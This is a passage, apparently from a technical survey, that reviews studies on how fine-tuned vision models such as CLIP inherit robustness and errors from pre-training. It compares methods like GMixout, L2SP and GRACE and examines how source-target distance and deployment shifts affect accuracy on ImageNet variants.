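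With a ViT-B/32, the λ₂ term alone raised average accuracy on shifted images from 45.4% to 48.5%, still below the 49.8% of zero-shot CLIP. Both terms together gave 52.2%. However, the λ₁ term preserves the pre-trained outputs whether they are right or wrong. Only the classification loss counteracts inherited errors, and it applies to the unaltered images.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues start from ensembles, in which several models are combined. For the average of M networks trained in the same way, they use an approximate formula for the expected error on shifted images:

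error ≈ bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M

Another term in the error grows as the networks' weights move apart. Adding more networks reduces the variance but does not remove the bias or the covariance, which is large when the networks' errors are correlated.

Training many networks is expensive, so their method, GMixout, imitates an ensemble in one training run. It trains a random tenth of the weights for a while, with the rest fixed at reference values, then draws a new tenth. An older method, Mixout, draws a new selection at every step and always uses the pre-trained weights as the reference. GMixout keeps each selection for many steps, so the partial networks have time to become different, and updates the reference between selections:

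new reference = λ × old reference + (1 − λ) × current weights

With λ = 0.5, the reference moves halfway to the current weights each time. In a test on DomainNet, predictions from networks in the same run were nearly identical when the selection changed at every step and much more varied when it changed less often.

GMixout's moving reference matters because returning to the pre-trained weights does not always help. Zero-shot CLIP did badly on wildlife photographs from new locations. On these photographs, Mixout, which returns to the pre-trained weights, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, averaged over species) of 32.9, compared with 36.4 for full fine-tuning and 38.4 for GMixout.

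#### Comparing the methods on one CLIP model

Three other methods are useful for comparison. L2SP penalises weights for moving away from their pre-trained values. A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, here five. GRACE, Chopra and colleagues' method, trains small additions to the weights and makes the model resist harmful changes to both the images and the weights. The table gives each method's percentage-point change in accuracy from zero-shot CLIP in the same study. All results use a ViT-B/16.

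| Method | Study | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with zero-shot weights | Chopra and colleagues | +14.2 | +11.2 | +3.3 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| GRACE | Chopra and colleagues | +14.0 | +10.3 | +1.0 | −9.8 | −18.9 |
| Constraining outputs | Yuan and colleagues | +15.0 | +11.8 | +4.5 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| L2SP | Yuan and colleagues | +7.2 | +6.4 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
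| GMixout | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | +14.6 | +11.6 | +3.8 | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| Model soup | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | +16.2 | +12.9 | +4.3 | −7.5 | −6.3 |

Constraining the outputs looks best overall, although differences of a point or two between studies mean little because the training recipes differ. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on four models, and with each one it scored higher than zero-shot CLIP on average over the shifted sets. On ImageNet-R it scored 1.2 to 3.1 points lower than zero-shot CLIP with every model, but gains on ImageNet-V2 and Sketch made up for this.

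Only L2SP lost no accuracy on ImageNet-R, but it missed almost half the gain on ImageNet. With the ViT-B/32, however, L2SP gained 14.3 points on ImageNet and lost 9.2 on ImageNet-R. The strength of the penalty, relative to the model and the learning rate, probably determines how much a method gains on ImageNet and loses on ImageNet-R.

The model soup helps to show how much of the new error is noise. In the same study, full fine-tuning lost 11.4 points on ImageNet-R, while the average of five fine-tuned networks lost 7.5. About two thirds of the loss therefore remained after averaging had cancelled most of the differences between runs, which suggests that fine-tuning introduces many of the same errors each time. If anything, the systematic share is larger, because averaging also moves the weights back towards their common starting point and so can undo some systematic errors too.

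GMixout's advantage over simpler methods depends on the task. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, it averaged 60.7% accuracy, only slightly better than the 60.5% from training a fixed random tenth of the weights. In that test, limiting the number of trained weights may matter more than imitating an ensemble. On DomainNet, GMixout scored 72.6%, while training the fixed tenth scored 69.4%, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 70.1%.

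GRACE raised accuracy on deliberately altered ImageNet images from 0% to 32.4%, so it repaired fragile features that the other methods left alone. But it did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-A. For the ViT-B/32, the abstract reports an average of 57.0% on shifted data, close to CLIP's 57.4%, but half of that average comes from eight other datasets, such as pets and textures. On ImageNet-R alone, GRACE scored 58.5%, while zero-shot CLIP scored 68.8%.

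### Whether attention or features carry robustness

If we knew which part of a pre-trained network makes it robust, a fine-tuning method could protect that part and let the rest change. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested one candidate, the attention maps, which record how much the network draws on each part of an image when processing every other part. The experiments used small vision transformers and 100 ImageNet classes. The teacher network had learned without labels, by reconstructing hidden parts of images. One group of students started from the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned as usual. Another started from random weights and learned to copy only the teacher's attention maps while training on the labels.

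The copying worked almost perfectly. On new images, the copied attention maps were on average 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned networks' maps were, even though the fine-tuned networks had started as exact copies of the teacher. Yet when training stopped according to a preset rule, the networks with copied attention kept a smaller share of their accuracy on shifted images than the fine-tuned networks did. Copying the teacher's attention maps was therefore not enough to match the fine-tuned networks' robustness.

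Much of this gap came from stopping training too early. When Ponnock ran the full training schedule, the gap fell below a preset threshold in two of three runs, while the attention maps hardly changed. In a further test, a penalty made different parts of the image attend to less similar places. This moved the attention pattern by half the distance between those of the copied and fine-tuned networks but had no detectable effect on robustness.

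Ponnock concludes that the results are consistent with the deficit lying in the features rather than the attention maps. The evidence is mostly by elimination, since no experiment transplanted the features. Because the gap largely closed with more training, there may also be little lasting deficit to explain. The tests are narrow too, since only 15 of the 100 classes appear in ImageNet-A and 19 in ImageNet-R.

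The study found that effective robustness rose with longer training, but this result depends on how Ponnock defines the term. Ponnock divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy, and that ratio rises even for a network that only moves along the usual line. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, an ordinary accuracy of 50% predicts 38.0% on the shifted images, a ratio of 0.76, and 80% predicts 68.8%, a ratio of 0.86. Effective robustness as defined elsewhere is zero at both points. When Ponnock recomputed the results with the usual definition, effective robustness tended to fall with longer training, consistent with the finding that robustness fades during fine-tuning.

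The CLIP weight-change study's results on ordinary images also suggest that most repairs depend more on what the network computes from each part of an image than on which parts it combines. Changes to the attention weights that determine which parts the network combines recovered only 13% to 35% of the accuracy gain on their own, much less than changes to the other attention weights or the MLPs did.

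## How the distance between pre-training and target data affects inheritance

Most of the CLIP experiments above used ImageNet photographs for fine-tuning, and these look much like the images CLIP was pre-trained on. X-rays and line drawings look very different. A network might inherit less when the target data is further from the pre-training data, because fine-tuning has to replace more of the old features.

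A feature that stops being useful can still survive training and cause errors later, like the second weight in the two-weight example. Greater distance between the pre-training and target data could therefore remove the benefits of pre-training faster than it removes the harm.

### What "distance" can mean

Two sets of images can differ in visual style, in their classes, or in the invariances they require. A network is invariant to a change in an image, such as a rotation, if its features stay the same after the change. Researchers can also measure the distance between the two sets in a network's feature space.

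A dataset is often close to the pre-training data by one of these distances and far from it by another. Photographs of 196 car models resemble ImageNet in style but have much finer classes, while ImageNet Sketch has the same classes in a different style. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares ImageNet and its variants using the optimal transport dataset distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one labelled collection into another. The black-and-white sketches were furthest from the other collections when the distance was computed on raw pixels, but ObjectNet, a set of ordinary colour photographs, was furthest when it was computed on the features of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer.

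How far weights move during fine-tuning is no better as a standard. In the weight distances from Neyshabur and colleagues given earlier, the network fine-tuned on X-rays moved furthest from its pre-trained weights. But an appendix table in the same paper, which uses a different scale, shows the X-ray network moving least and the quick-drawing network moving most. The X-ray networks also trained for twice as many passes over the data and with larger batches, so the movement partly reflects the training settings.

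### Photographs, clip art, X-rays and quick drawings

Neyshabur and colleagues ordered four target collections by how much they look like natural photographs: DomainNet's photographs, its clip art, the CheXpert X-rays and DomainNet's quick drawings. They used 50,000 training images from each. Pre-training helped most on the photographs, and it made training faster on all four.

The order of the datasets by distance was judged by eye. Only the three DomainNet collections allow a clean comparison, because they share 345 classes and differ mainly in style. The X-ray task instead has five yes-or-no findings. X-rays also seem to be less varied, which may be why the X-ray networks were the only ones to overfit badly.

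### Shuffled blocks

The researchers made the target images steadily less natural, without changing their labels, by cutting each 224 × 224 pixel image into square blocks and shuffling the blocks at random. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while small ones preserve only short edges and textures. Blocks of one pixel preserve only the collection of colours in the image. In a final condition, the researchers shuffled the pixels' red, green and blue values separately.

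They measured the benefit of pre-training relative to the accuracy of the fine-tuned network:

relative benefit = (fine-tuned accuracy − scratch accuracy) / fine-tuned accuracy

The relative benefit is 22% for the clip-art accuracies given earlier, 74.32% and 57.91%. As the blocks shrank, both networks became less accurate, and the relative benefit fell on photographs and clip art. We would expect this if much of the benefit comes from reusing visual features that shuffling destroys.

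On quick drawings, the relative benefit showed no such decline. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that something other than visual features helps there. That may be right, but when both accuracies fall, the relative benefit can stay the same while the gap between the accuracies shrinks. Accuracies of 75% and 60% give a relative benefit of 20%, and so do accuracies of 10% and 8%, although the gap is 15 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

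The results for training speed are clearer. The researchers measured speed by the average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data. As the blocks shrank, speed stayed fairly stable for the pre-trained networks but dropped sharply for the networks trained from scratch. Single-pixel blocks leave no edges or shapes to recognise, so something else must make the pre-trained networks train faster.

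The paper attributes it to "low-level statistics", such as the distribution of pixel values. Another possible explanation is that pre-trained weights have a convenient scale for training. The paper cites earlier work on medical images that found that the scale of the weights played a role, but its own experiment does not separate the two explanations. Randomly reordering the pre-trained weights within each layer could separate them, because it would destroy the features but preserve the scale.

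Pre-training can help on a distant task even if the network reuses none of the visual features it learned. A gain in accuracy or training speed is therefore poor evidence that particular features, and the errors they cause, have carried over. The shuffling experiment measured only accuracy and training speed, not which images the networks got wrong.

### Earlier pre-training checkpoints

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from weights saved at different points during pre-training. On photographs and clip art, weights saved later gave higher final accuracy, up to about the 60th pass through ImageNet. On quick drawings, accuracy levelled off after about the tenth pass. The model seems to learn what helps with drawings early in pre-training, and the later learning, which is probably more specialised, adds little.

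ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which pre-trained weights were best for fine-tuning. Accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell, but weights saved just before and just after each jump worked about equally well.

This experiment again measured accuracy and speed, but it suggests a good way to look for inherited errors. Networks fine-tuned on drawings should be about equally accurate whether they start from the weights from the tenth pass of pre-training or the last, so the accuracy gap that complicated the clip-art comparison would be small. If the two networks fail on different drawings more often than two runs from the same starting weights do, late pre-training affects which errors a network makes even where it no longer raises accuracy.

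### Missing, surplus and harmful invariances

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, built artificial images to control exactly which invariances a task required. They pasted photographs of 61 objects onto natural backgrounds and applied up to 18 kinds of change, such as rotation, blur or a shift in colour. They pre-trained pairs of networks on the same objects, one with the changes that the target task would contain and the other with different changes. They then froze the features and trained a new final layer to recognise the target objects.

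The network with matching invariances did better in every comparison. A similar test on CIFAR-10 photographs gave the same result, and making up for the wrong invariances there took roughly 20 times as many pre-training images.

The direction of the mismatch matters too. The researchers pre-trained eight networks, the first with one kind of change and each later one with an additional kind. Networks that were invariant to more kinds of change than the target task required still scored almost 100%, while those invariant to fewer scored much lower. A distance measure that gives the same value for moving from eight kinds of change to one as for moving from one to eight therefore cannot capture this difference.

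A surplus invariance does cause harm if it removes information the target task needs. To show this, Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects onto CIFAR-10 photographs at random, so each combined image could be labelled by the class of the photograph or of the object. The table gives accuracy on the combined images after linear probing, where guessing would give 10%.

| Pre-training images | Pre-training labels | Recognising the object | Recognising the photograph |
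|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Photograph | 56% | 89% |
| Combined images | Photograph | 15% | 97% |
| Combined images | Object | 100% | 13% |
| Objects only | Object | 25% | 28% |

The second network had pre-trained on exactly the kind of image in the target task, but it was much worse at recognising the objects than the first network, which had never seen them. The objects were irrelevant to the label during the second network's pre-training, so it learned features that did not respond to them. It inherited a more harmful trait than the first network did, even though its pre-training data was closer to the target task in visual style.

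The researchers also tested whether invariances survive when the images change. They took two versions of an image that differ only in the transformation applied, measured the distance between their features, and divided it by the average distance between random images. A score of 0 means complete invariance. The table gives average scores for ResNet-18s that each learned one kind of transformation on the artificial images.

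| Test images | Change seen in training | Other changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

About half of the learned difference remained on random patterns, which look nothing like the training images. The scores vary a lot between kinds of change (standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.21), so the sizes of these differences are approximate. The trait weakened with distance but did not disappear, and we expect a harmful invariance to do the same.

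These tests used frozen features. When Speicher and colleagues then trained all the weights on 200 artificial images, the network with matching invariances kept a clear advantage, but with 2,000 images the advantage mostly disappeared. The amount of target data therefore matters as well as the distance, as it did for the gender bias in faces. The study measured accuracy and feature sensitivity but did not compare individual errors.

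### Task-relatedness

A different approach is to prove a limit on how badly a pre-trained network can do on a new task. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, start from a reference task on which the network's performance is known. The reference task does not have to be the pre-training task, which is useful because the training data of models like CLIP are often not public. With the features fixed, they prove that

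target loss ≤ re-weighted reference loss + H(target labels | reference labels) + τW

The first term is the loss on the reference task, with more weight on the classes that matter for the target. H is the conditional entropy, which is zero if each reference class corresponds to exactly one target class and grows as the correspondence becomes less certain. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the reference features must move to match the target features after a linear transformation has brought the two sets as close as possible. The constant τ limits how fast the loss can change as the features move. A smaller sum means the tasks are more closely related.

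The bound depends on more than distance, because its first term also reflects how well the network does on the reference task. Mehra and colleagues show this with CLIP and three sets of digit images. MNIST-M is in colour, so it looks more like SVHN, which has colour images of house numbers, than like the greyscale digits in MNIST. But the bound for MNIST-M was lower with MNIST as the reference (2.48) than with SVHN (2.65), because a linear probe on CLIP reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and only 61% on SVHN. After they fine-tuned CLIP on each reference task, SVHN became the better reference for MNIST-M.

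The bound is too loose to guarantee much here. A classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so both bounds allow a result worse than guessing. The actual loss was 2.20. In most of the experiments, the researchers also paired the reference and target classes at random, which sets H to zero, so the results provide little evidence about whether similar classes help.

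The measure may be more useful for choosing a network. Across five pre-trained networks, its correlation with accuracy after full fine-tuning was −0.77 on pets, −0.97 on textures and −0.72 on aircraft. With only five networks, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so only the textures result is significant. An older score, LEEP, had a stronger average correlation (0.90 against 0.82, ignoring the sign). Both the bound and the correlations concern average performance, so two networks with the same score could fail on different images.

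### Fragility as the images become noisier

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, asked how distance affects adversarial fragility. They started from networks that had trained on deliberately altered images and were therefore fairly robust. Their adversarial sensitivity score measures how far a small change δ can move the features:

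score = average over images of the largest ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂

The score resembles the steepness that Zhang and colleagues measured on letters, but it fixes the maximum size of δ instead of dividing by it. Computing the score requires no labels or fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues prove that, with a linear probe, an attack can raise the average loss by at most 2L times the score, where L is the length of the longest row of weights in the final layer.

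The next experiment increased the distance between source and target data in steps by adding noise or blur to the CIFAR-100 images. It used a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new linear probe on each altered version. The classes stayed the same, so only the appearance of the images changed.

| Target images | Score | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
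| Noise, level 1 | 0.892 | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Noise, level 2 | 0.915 | 65.3% | 43.3% |
| Noise, level 5 | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Blur, level 1 | 1.001 | 65.4% | 41.2% |
| Blur, level 2 | 1.031 | 65.7% | 40.3% |
| Blur, level 5 | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

Fragility increased with every step. The strongest noise and the strongest blur lowered ordinary accuracy by almost the same amount, but accuracy under attack was 5.4 points lower with the blur than with the noise. Two targets that are equally distant as measured by accuracy can therefore differ in fragility. The bound is loose, since it allows the loss on clean images to rise by about 5.5 and the measured rise was 0.82.

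The score also depends on how much the images are enlarged. With a robust ImageNet network, enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images to 256 pixels gave a score of 15.7 and 16% accuracy under attack. Enlarging them to only 128 pixels gave a score of 12.7 and 57% accuracy under attack, but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points.

After full fine-tuning, the score is no longer related to robustness. The table compares accuracy under attack for three target datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of buildings and landscapes. The attacks on the CIFAR-100 network allowed pixel changes eight times as large as those on the other network, so the two networks' results cannot be compared.

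| Robust network | Target | Score before adaptation | Attacked, linear probe | Attacked, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 56.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 56.2% | 40.0% |

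After full fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 network was most robust on Fashion-MNIST, the most distant target by this score, and least robust on the closest target. This may only be because robustness is easier to achieve on clothing images. Networks trained from scratch on the same datasets would help settle this, but the study does not include them.

These experiments show a network losing robustness, but they do not show what happens to an ordinary network's fragile features as the distance between pre-training and target data grows.

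### ImageNet-RIB and the choice of pre-training data

Hwang and colleagues measured these distances as part of a larger test called ImageNet-RIB, which uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted photographs and ObjectNet. For each variant, they fine-tuned a network on it, tested the network on the other seven, and recorded the average change in accuracy.

The table gives results for five ViT-B/16 networks with different pre-training data, averaged over all eight variants. All five had also been trained on ordinary ImageNet before the test. The accuracies before and after were calculated from the paper's figures.

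| Pre-training data | Accuracy before | Change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| Larger ImageNet (14 million images) | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
| Larger ImageNet, stronger augmentation | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B (two billion captioned images) | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two networks with the most pre-training data were the best before fine-tuning and by far the worst afterwards. They also differed from the ImageNet networks in learning from captions rather than class labels. But among CLIP models, too, those pre-trained on more data lost more accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 by 7.3 points when it had been pre-trained on 100 million images from LAION, 23.8 points with 400 million and 33.0 points with two billion.

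Newer designs also lost a lot of accuracy. The average drop was 25.7 points for SigLIP 2, an image-text model from 2025, and 16.9 points for a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pre-trained on LAION-2B.

However, the size of these losses depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments used gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, which is closer to usual practice for CLIP, the LAION-2B network in the table lost only 4.8 points, and the networks pre-trained on ImageNet changed by less than three.

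Hwang and colleagues stress that the networks with the most pre-training data still lost the most accuracy. But a loss of 4.8 points leaves the LAION-2B network at about 56.7%, while the network pre-trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes would reach at most about 46%. The paper claims that more pre-training data can leave a network less accurate in absolute terms. That holds for the harsher settings, but not in this comparison, which used the gentler ones. The researchers did not try the gentler settings on SigLIP 2 or ConvNeXt.

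#### Losses without much distance

Source-target distance does not seem to explain the losses, since they can be large even when the target images look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers used the harsher settings to fine-tune the same networks on the ImageNet validation set, which has the same classes and style as the training images the networks had already seen. The LAION-2B network still lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 32.5 on ImageNet-R, while the network pre-trained only on ImageNet gained 0.4 and 2.9.

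Fine-tuning on photographs of 196 car models gave similar results. Average accuracy on the eight variants fell from 48.7% to 4.8% for the ViT-B/32 pre-trained on LAION-2B, and from 38.6% to 28.6% for the version pre-trained on 100 million images. Hwang and colleagues point to the small size of the fine-tuning sets as a major cause, since training CLIP on fewer ImageNet photographs per class also made the drop in accuracy larger.

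Networks seemed to forget more of the old task when the fine-tuning set was further from ImageNet in feature space. For four networks, the correlations between this distance and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet after fine-tuning were between −0.64 and −0.77. These are suggestive at best, because the researchers left out the variants made from ImageNet's own validation images, and the remaining five fine-tuning sets are again too few for correlations of this size to be significant. The distance did not consistently predict accuracy on the shifted variants, which bears more directly on which weaknesses survive.

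All these results are changes in accuracy. A drop of 38 points means the network makes many new errors, but it does not show whether its other errors are the same ones it made before.

### Whether greater distance means less inheritance

Models tend to inherit fewer useful features from pre-training when the target data are more distant from the pre-training data. Pre-training added less accuracy on clip art and drawings than on photographs, and shuffling reduced its relative benefit on two of the three DomainNet styles. The last block of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 also kept far less of its pre-trained features on X-rays than on clip art. There are exceptions, such as the medical tasks on which pre-training on ImageNet worked better than pre-training on radiology images.

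The distance between pre-training and target data does not reliably predict whether a network will inherit harmful traits. On the noisy letters that Zhang and colleagues used, the dataset least like ImageNet, pre-training did not improve accuracy but still left the networks far more fragile than training from scratch did. With objects pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, pre-training on images closer to the target data did more harm.

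None of the five studies in this section shows whether individual errors become more or less common as the target data gets further from the pre-training data. Neyshabur and colleagues came closest, but they compared individual errors only on clip art and X-rays.

The three DomainNet styles would suit a direct test because they share the same classes. One could repeat the yellow-square experiment on all three, fine-tuning several copies of each network. If distance reduces inheritance, the extra errors caused by the squares should become rarer as the style moves from photographs to drawings. The experiment could instead show that distance shrinks the accuracy gained from pre-training but leaves these errors equally common.

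## How the shift between fine-tuning and deployment data affects inheritance

Deployment shifts vary in severity (how large the change is, such as a rotation by 10 or 80 degrees) and in kind (what changes). For inheritance, the most useful distinction is whether the deployment images contain anything the fine-tuning images lacked.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every new input could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data. For example, a network might learn to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If it then has to classify mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs, it has seen both kinds of photograph before, but it will often fail if it relies on the setting. A shift from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support, because the fine-tuning data has no photographs taken in the dark. Both kinds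 of shift can be slight or severe, and a reversed correlation is an example of a severe in-support shift.

The orthogonal-component theorem leads to a rule of thumb that pre-training can help with new kinds of input but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. The same reasoning applies to harm, so errors inherited from pre-training should also appear mainly on new kinds of input.

### Pre-trained networks on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch

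To see how much the benefit of pre-training varies, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pre-trained networks fine-tuned on it. The pre-trained networks had many different designs and were pre-trained on many different datasets. The largest had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

On ImageNet Sketch, some pre-trained networks scored well above the line fitted to the networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, none of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points. CLIP's results fit this pattern, since its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 almost disappeared during fine-tuning. Larger networks and more pre-training data therefore do not seem to be enough to make classifiers robust to some shifts.

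### Four artificial shifts

Sketches differ from photographs in many ways at once, so the researchers also altered ImageNet to make two shifts of each kind.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequency | Half of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support |
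| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

One study fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, in several ways, including linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Effective robustness was close to zero on the two in-support shifts and substantial on the two out-of-support shifts. The baseline line for effective robustness came from a single network trained from scratch and tested at different points in its training, so it is less well established than a line through many separate networks.

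The rule describes networks that have fitted the biased data well. CLIP kept substantial effective robustness, even to the misleading tint, when it started as a zero-shot classifier and was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or few passes through the data. A developer would be unlikely to choose these settings, because they generally gave lower accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that averaging a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one can reduce the effect of dataset biases, because the zero-shot model was not trained on the biased data.

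The other check varied how often the tint matched the class. Effective robustness stayed near zero at most levels but was higher when 90% of the images had their class's tint. The researchers suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support, because randomly tinted images are rare in the fine-tuning data and pre-trained networks may learn more from those few. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so roughly 128 per class still had a random tint.

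This makes it hard to draw the boundary between the two kinds of shift. In the cats and dogs example, which is meant to be clearly in-support, 10% of the animals also break the pattern. The deciding factor may be how many exceptions the network needs to learn from, and pre-training could change that number.

### Splitting real test sets

Real shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, and used its output to estimate how much more likely each image x was under the ImageNet distribution:

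p(x | ImageNet) / p(x | shifted) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] × [P(shifted) / P(ImageNet)]

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two collections. For ImageNet-V2, it is 0.1 because the classifier was given about 100,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 from V2. An image that looks equally typical of both collections has a ten in eleven chance of coming from ImageNet, which gives a ratio of 1. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support split and the rest into the out-of-support split. For ImageNet-V2, that cut-off corresponds to a chance of about two thirds that the image came from ImageNet.

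| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness, in-support | Effective robustness, out-of-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Small | Small |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small | Large |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small | Large |

The results for Sketch and ImageNet-R agree with the rule, but the in-support split of Sketch is so small that one image changes accuracy by 0.6 points. The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To control for this, the researchers measured each image's difficulty by how many networks trained from scratch got it wrong, then reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. Effective robustness on Sketch and ImageNet-R fell but remained much higher than on the in-support images.

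The classifier put 81% of ImageNet-V2 in the out-of-support split, yet pre-training barely helped there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may not be the main cause of errors on V2, since it looks much like ImageNet and may contain harder examples. The images in its two splits also look alike, so the classifier may have separated them using details that hardly affect recognition, such as differences in image compression.

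This explanation is plausible, but it makes the rule less useful for prediction. If pre-training helps only when the unfamiliar part of an image causes the error, knowing that a shift is out-of-support is not enough to tell whether pre-training will help.

### Last-layer retraining on satellite images

If pre-training helps with new kinds of input but not with biased data, it should work well with a method that corrects biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images. The fine-tuning images were from 2002 to 2012, and the test images were from later years, 2016 and 2017. Some regions of the world were also under-represented, so the researchers measured accuracy in the region where it was lowest.

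To address the bias, they used deep feature reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining. It trains a network as usual, then keeps the features fixed and retrains the final layer on data in which every group has the same total weight. If there are 900 images from one region and 100 from another, each image from the smaller region counts nine times as much. This can work if the network has already learned the features it needs and only the final layer relies on the wrong ones. It cannot fully remove a bias that is mixed into the useful features, as the yellow-square experiment showed for linear probing.

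Pre-training (starting from a CLIP ResNet-50) and retraining the last layer each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more. The researchers also compared the images each method corrected, meaning those that a network trained from scratch often got wrong and a network using the method got right. Averaging over 64 training runs removed much of the noise that made single pairs of networks hard to interpret in the clip-art comparison. Pre-training and last-layer retraining corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

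This is some of the best evidence that pre-training removes particular errors rather than a random share of them, but two details weaken it. We would also expect a small overlap if the corrections were independent. And the last-layer retraining used a validation set from outside the fine-tuning distribution, so some of its benefit may have come from new kinds of images rather than from balancing the regions.

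In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning images had misleading tints, and the test images had random tints and a black border. Pre-training and balancing the tints had more overlap in the images they corrected than in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest this is because every test image had both problems. Combining pre-training with balancing gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

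### Hair colour from 64 images

Another way to handle a bias is to choose better fine-tuning data. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can use gender as a clue to hair colour and then fail on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a small fine-tuning set without this clue. They took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so each photograph and its edited copy differed almost only in hair colour.

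Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness compared with training from scratch. Fine-tuning it on just 64 images from the edited set, half of them originals, gave high accuracy and effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples.

The edited fine-tuning set contained no men, so men were a new kind of input. At the same accuracy on women, the pre-trained network did better on men than the networks trained from scratch. This fits the rule because the edited data removed the bias, and pre-training helped the network handle people unlike those in the fine-tuning set.

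A simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked well, although editing worked better. Much of the gain may therefore come from leaving out men and balancing the classes. Some of the robustness may also have been present before fine-tuning, because CLIP began as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", and 64 images may have changed it little. Testing it before fine-tuning would show how much. The researchers also chose the training settings using averages over 32 different small sets, which a developer with only 64 images could not do.

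### Noisy and rotated digits

The results so far compare kinds of shift, mostly at a single severity. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead tests one kind of shift at a time, at increasing severity. It adds random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits in ten steps or rotates the digits by up to 100 degrees, and compares networks trained from scratch with ones pre-trained on ImageNet or as part of CLIP.

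The researchers adapted the pre-trained networks by linear probing only. The table shows the networks' accuracy (%) after training on clean, upright digits. Random guessing would give about 10%.

| Test digits | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Noise, level 1 | 39.8 | 55.4 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Noise, level 2 | 24.8 | 35.9 | 51.7 | 71.2 |
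| Noise, level 4 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| Rotated 10° | 97.3 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Rotated 30° | 89.2 | 83.6 | 90.3 | 87.5 |
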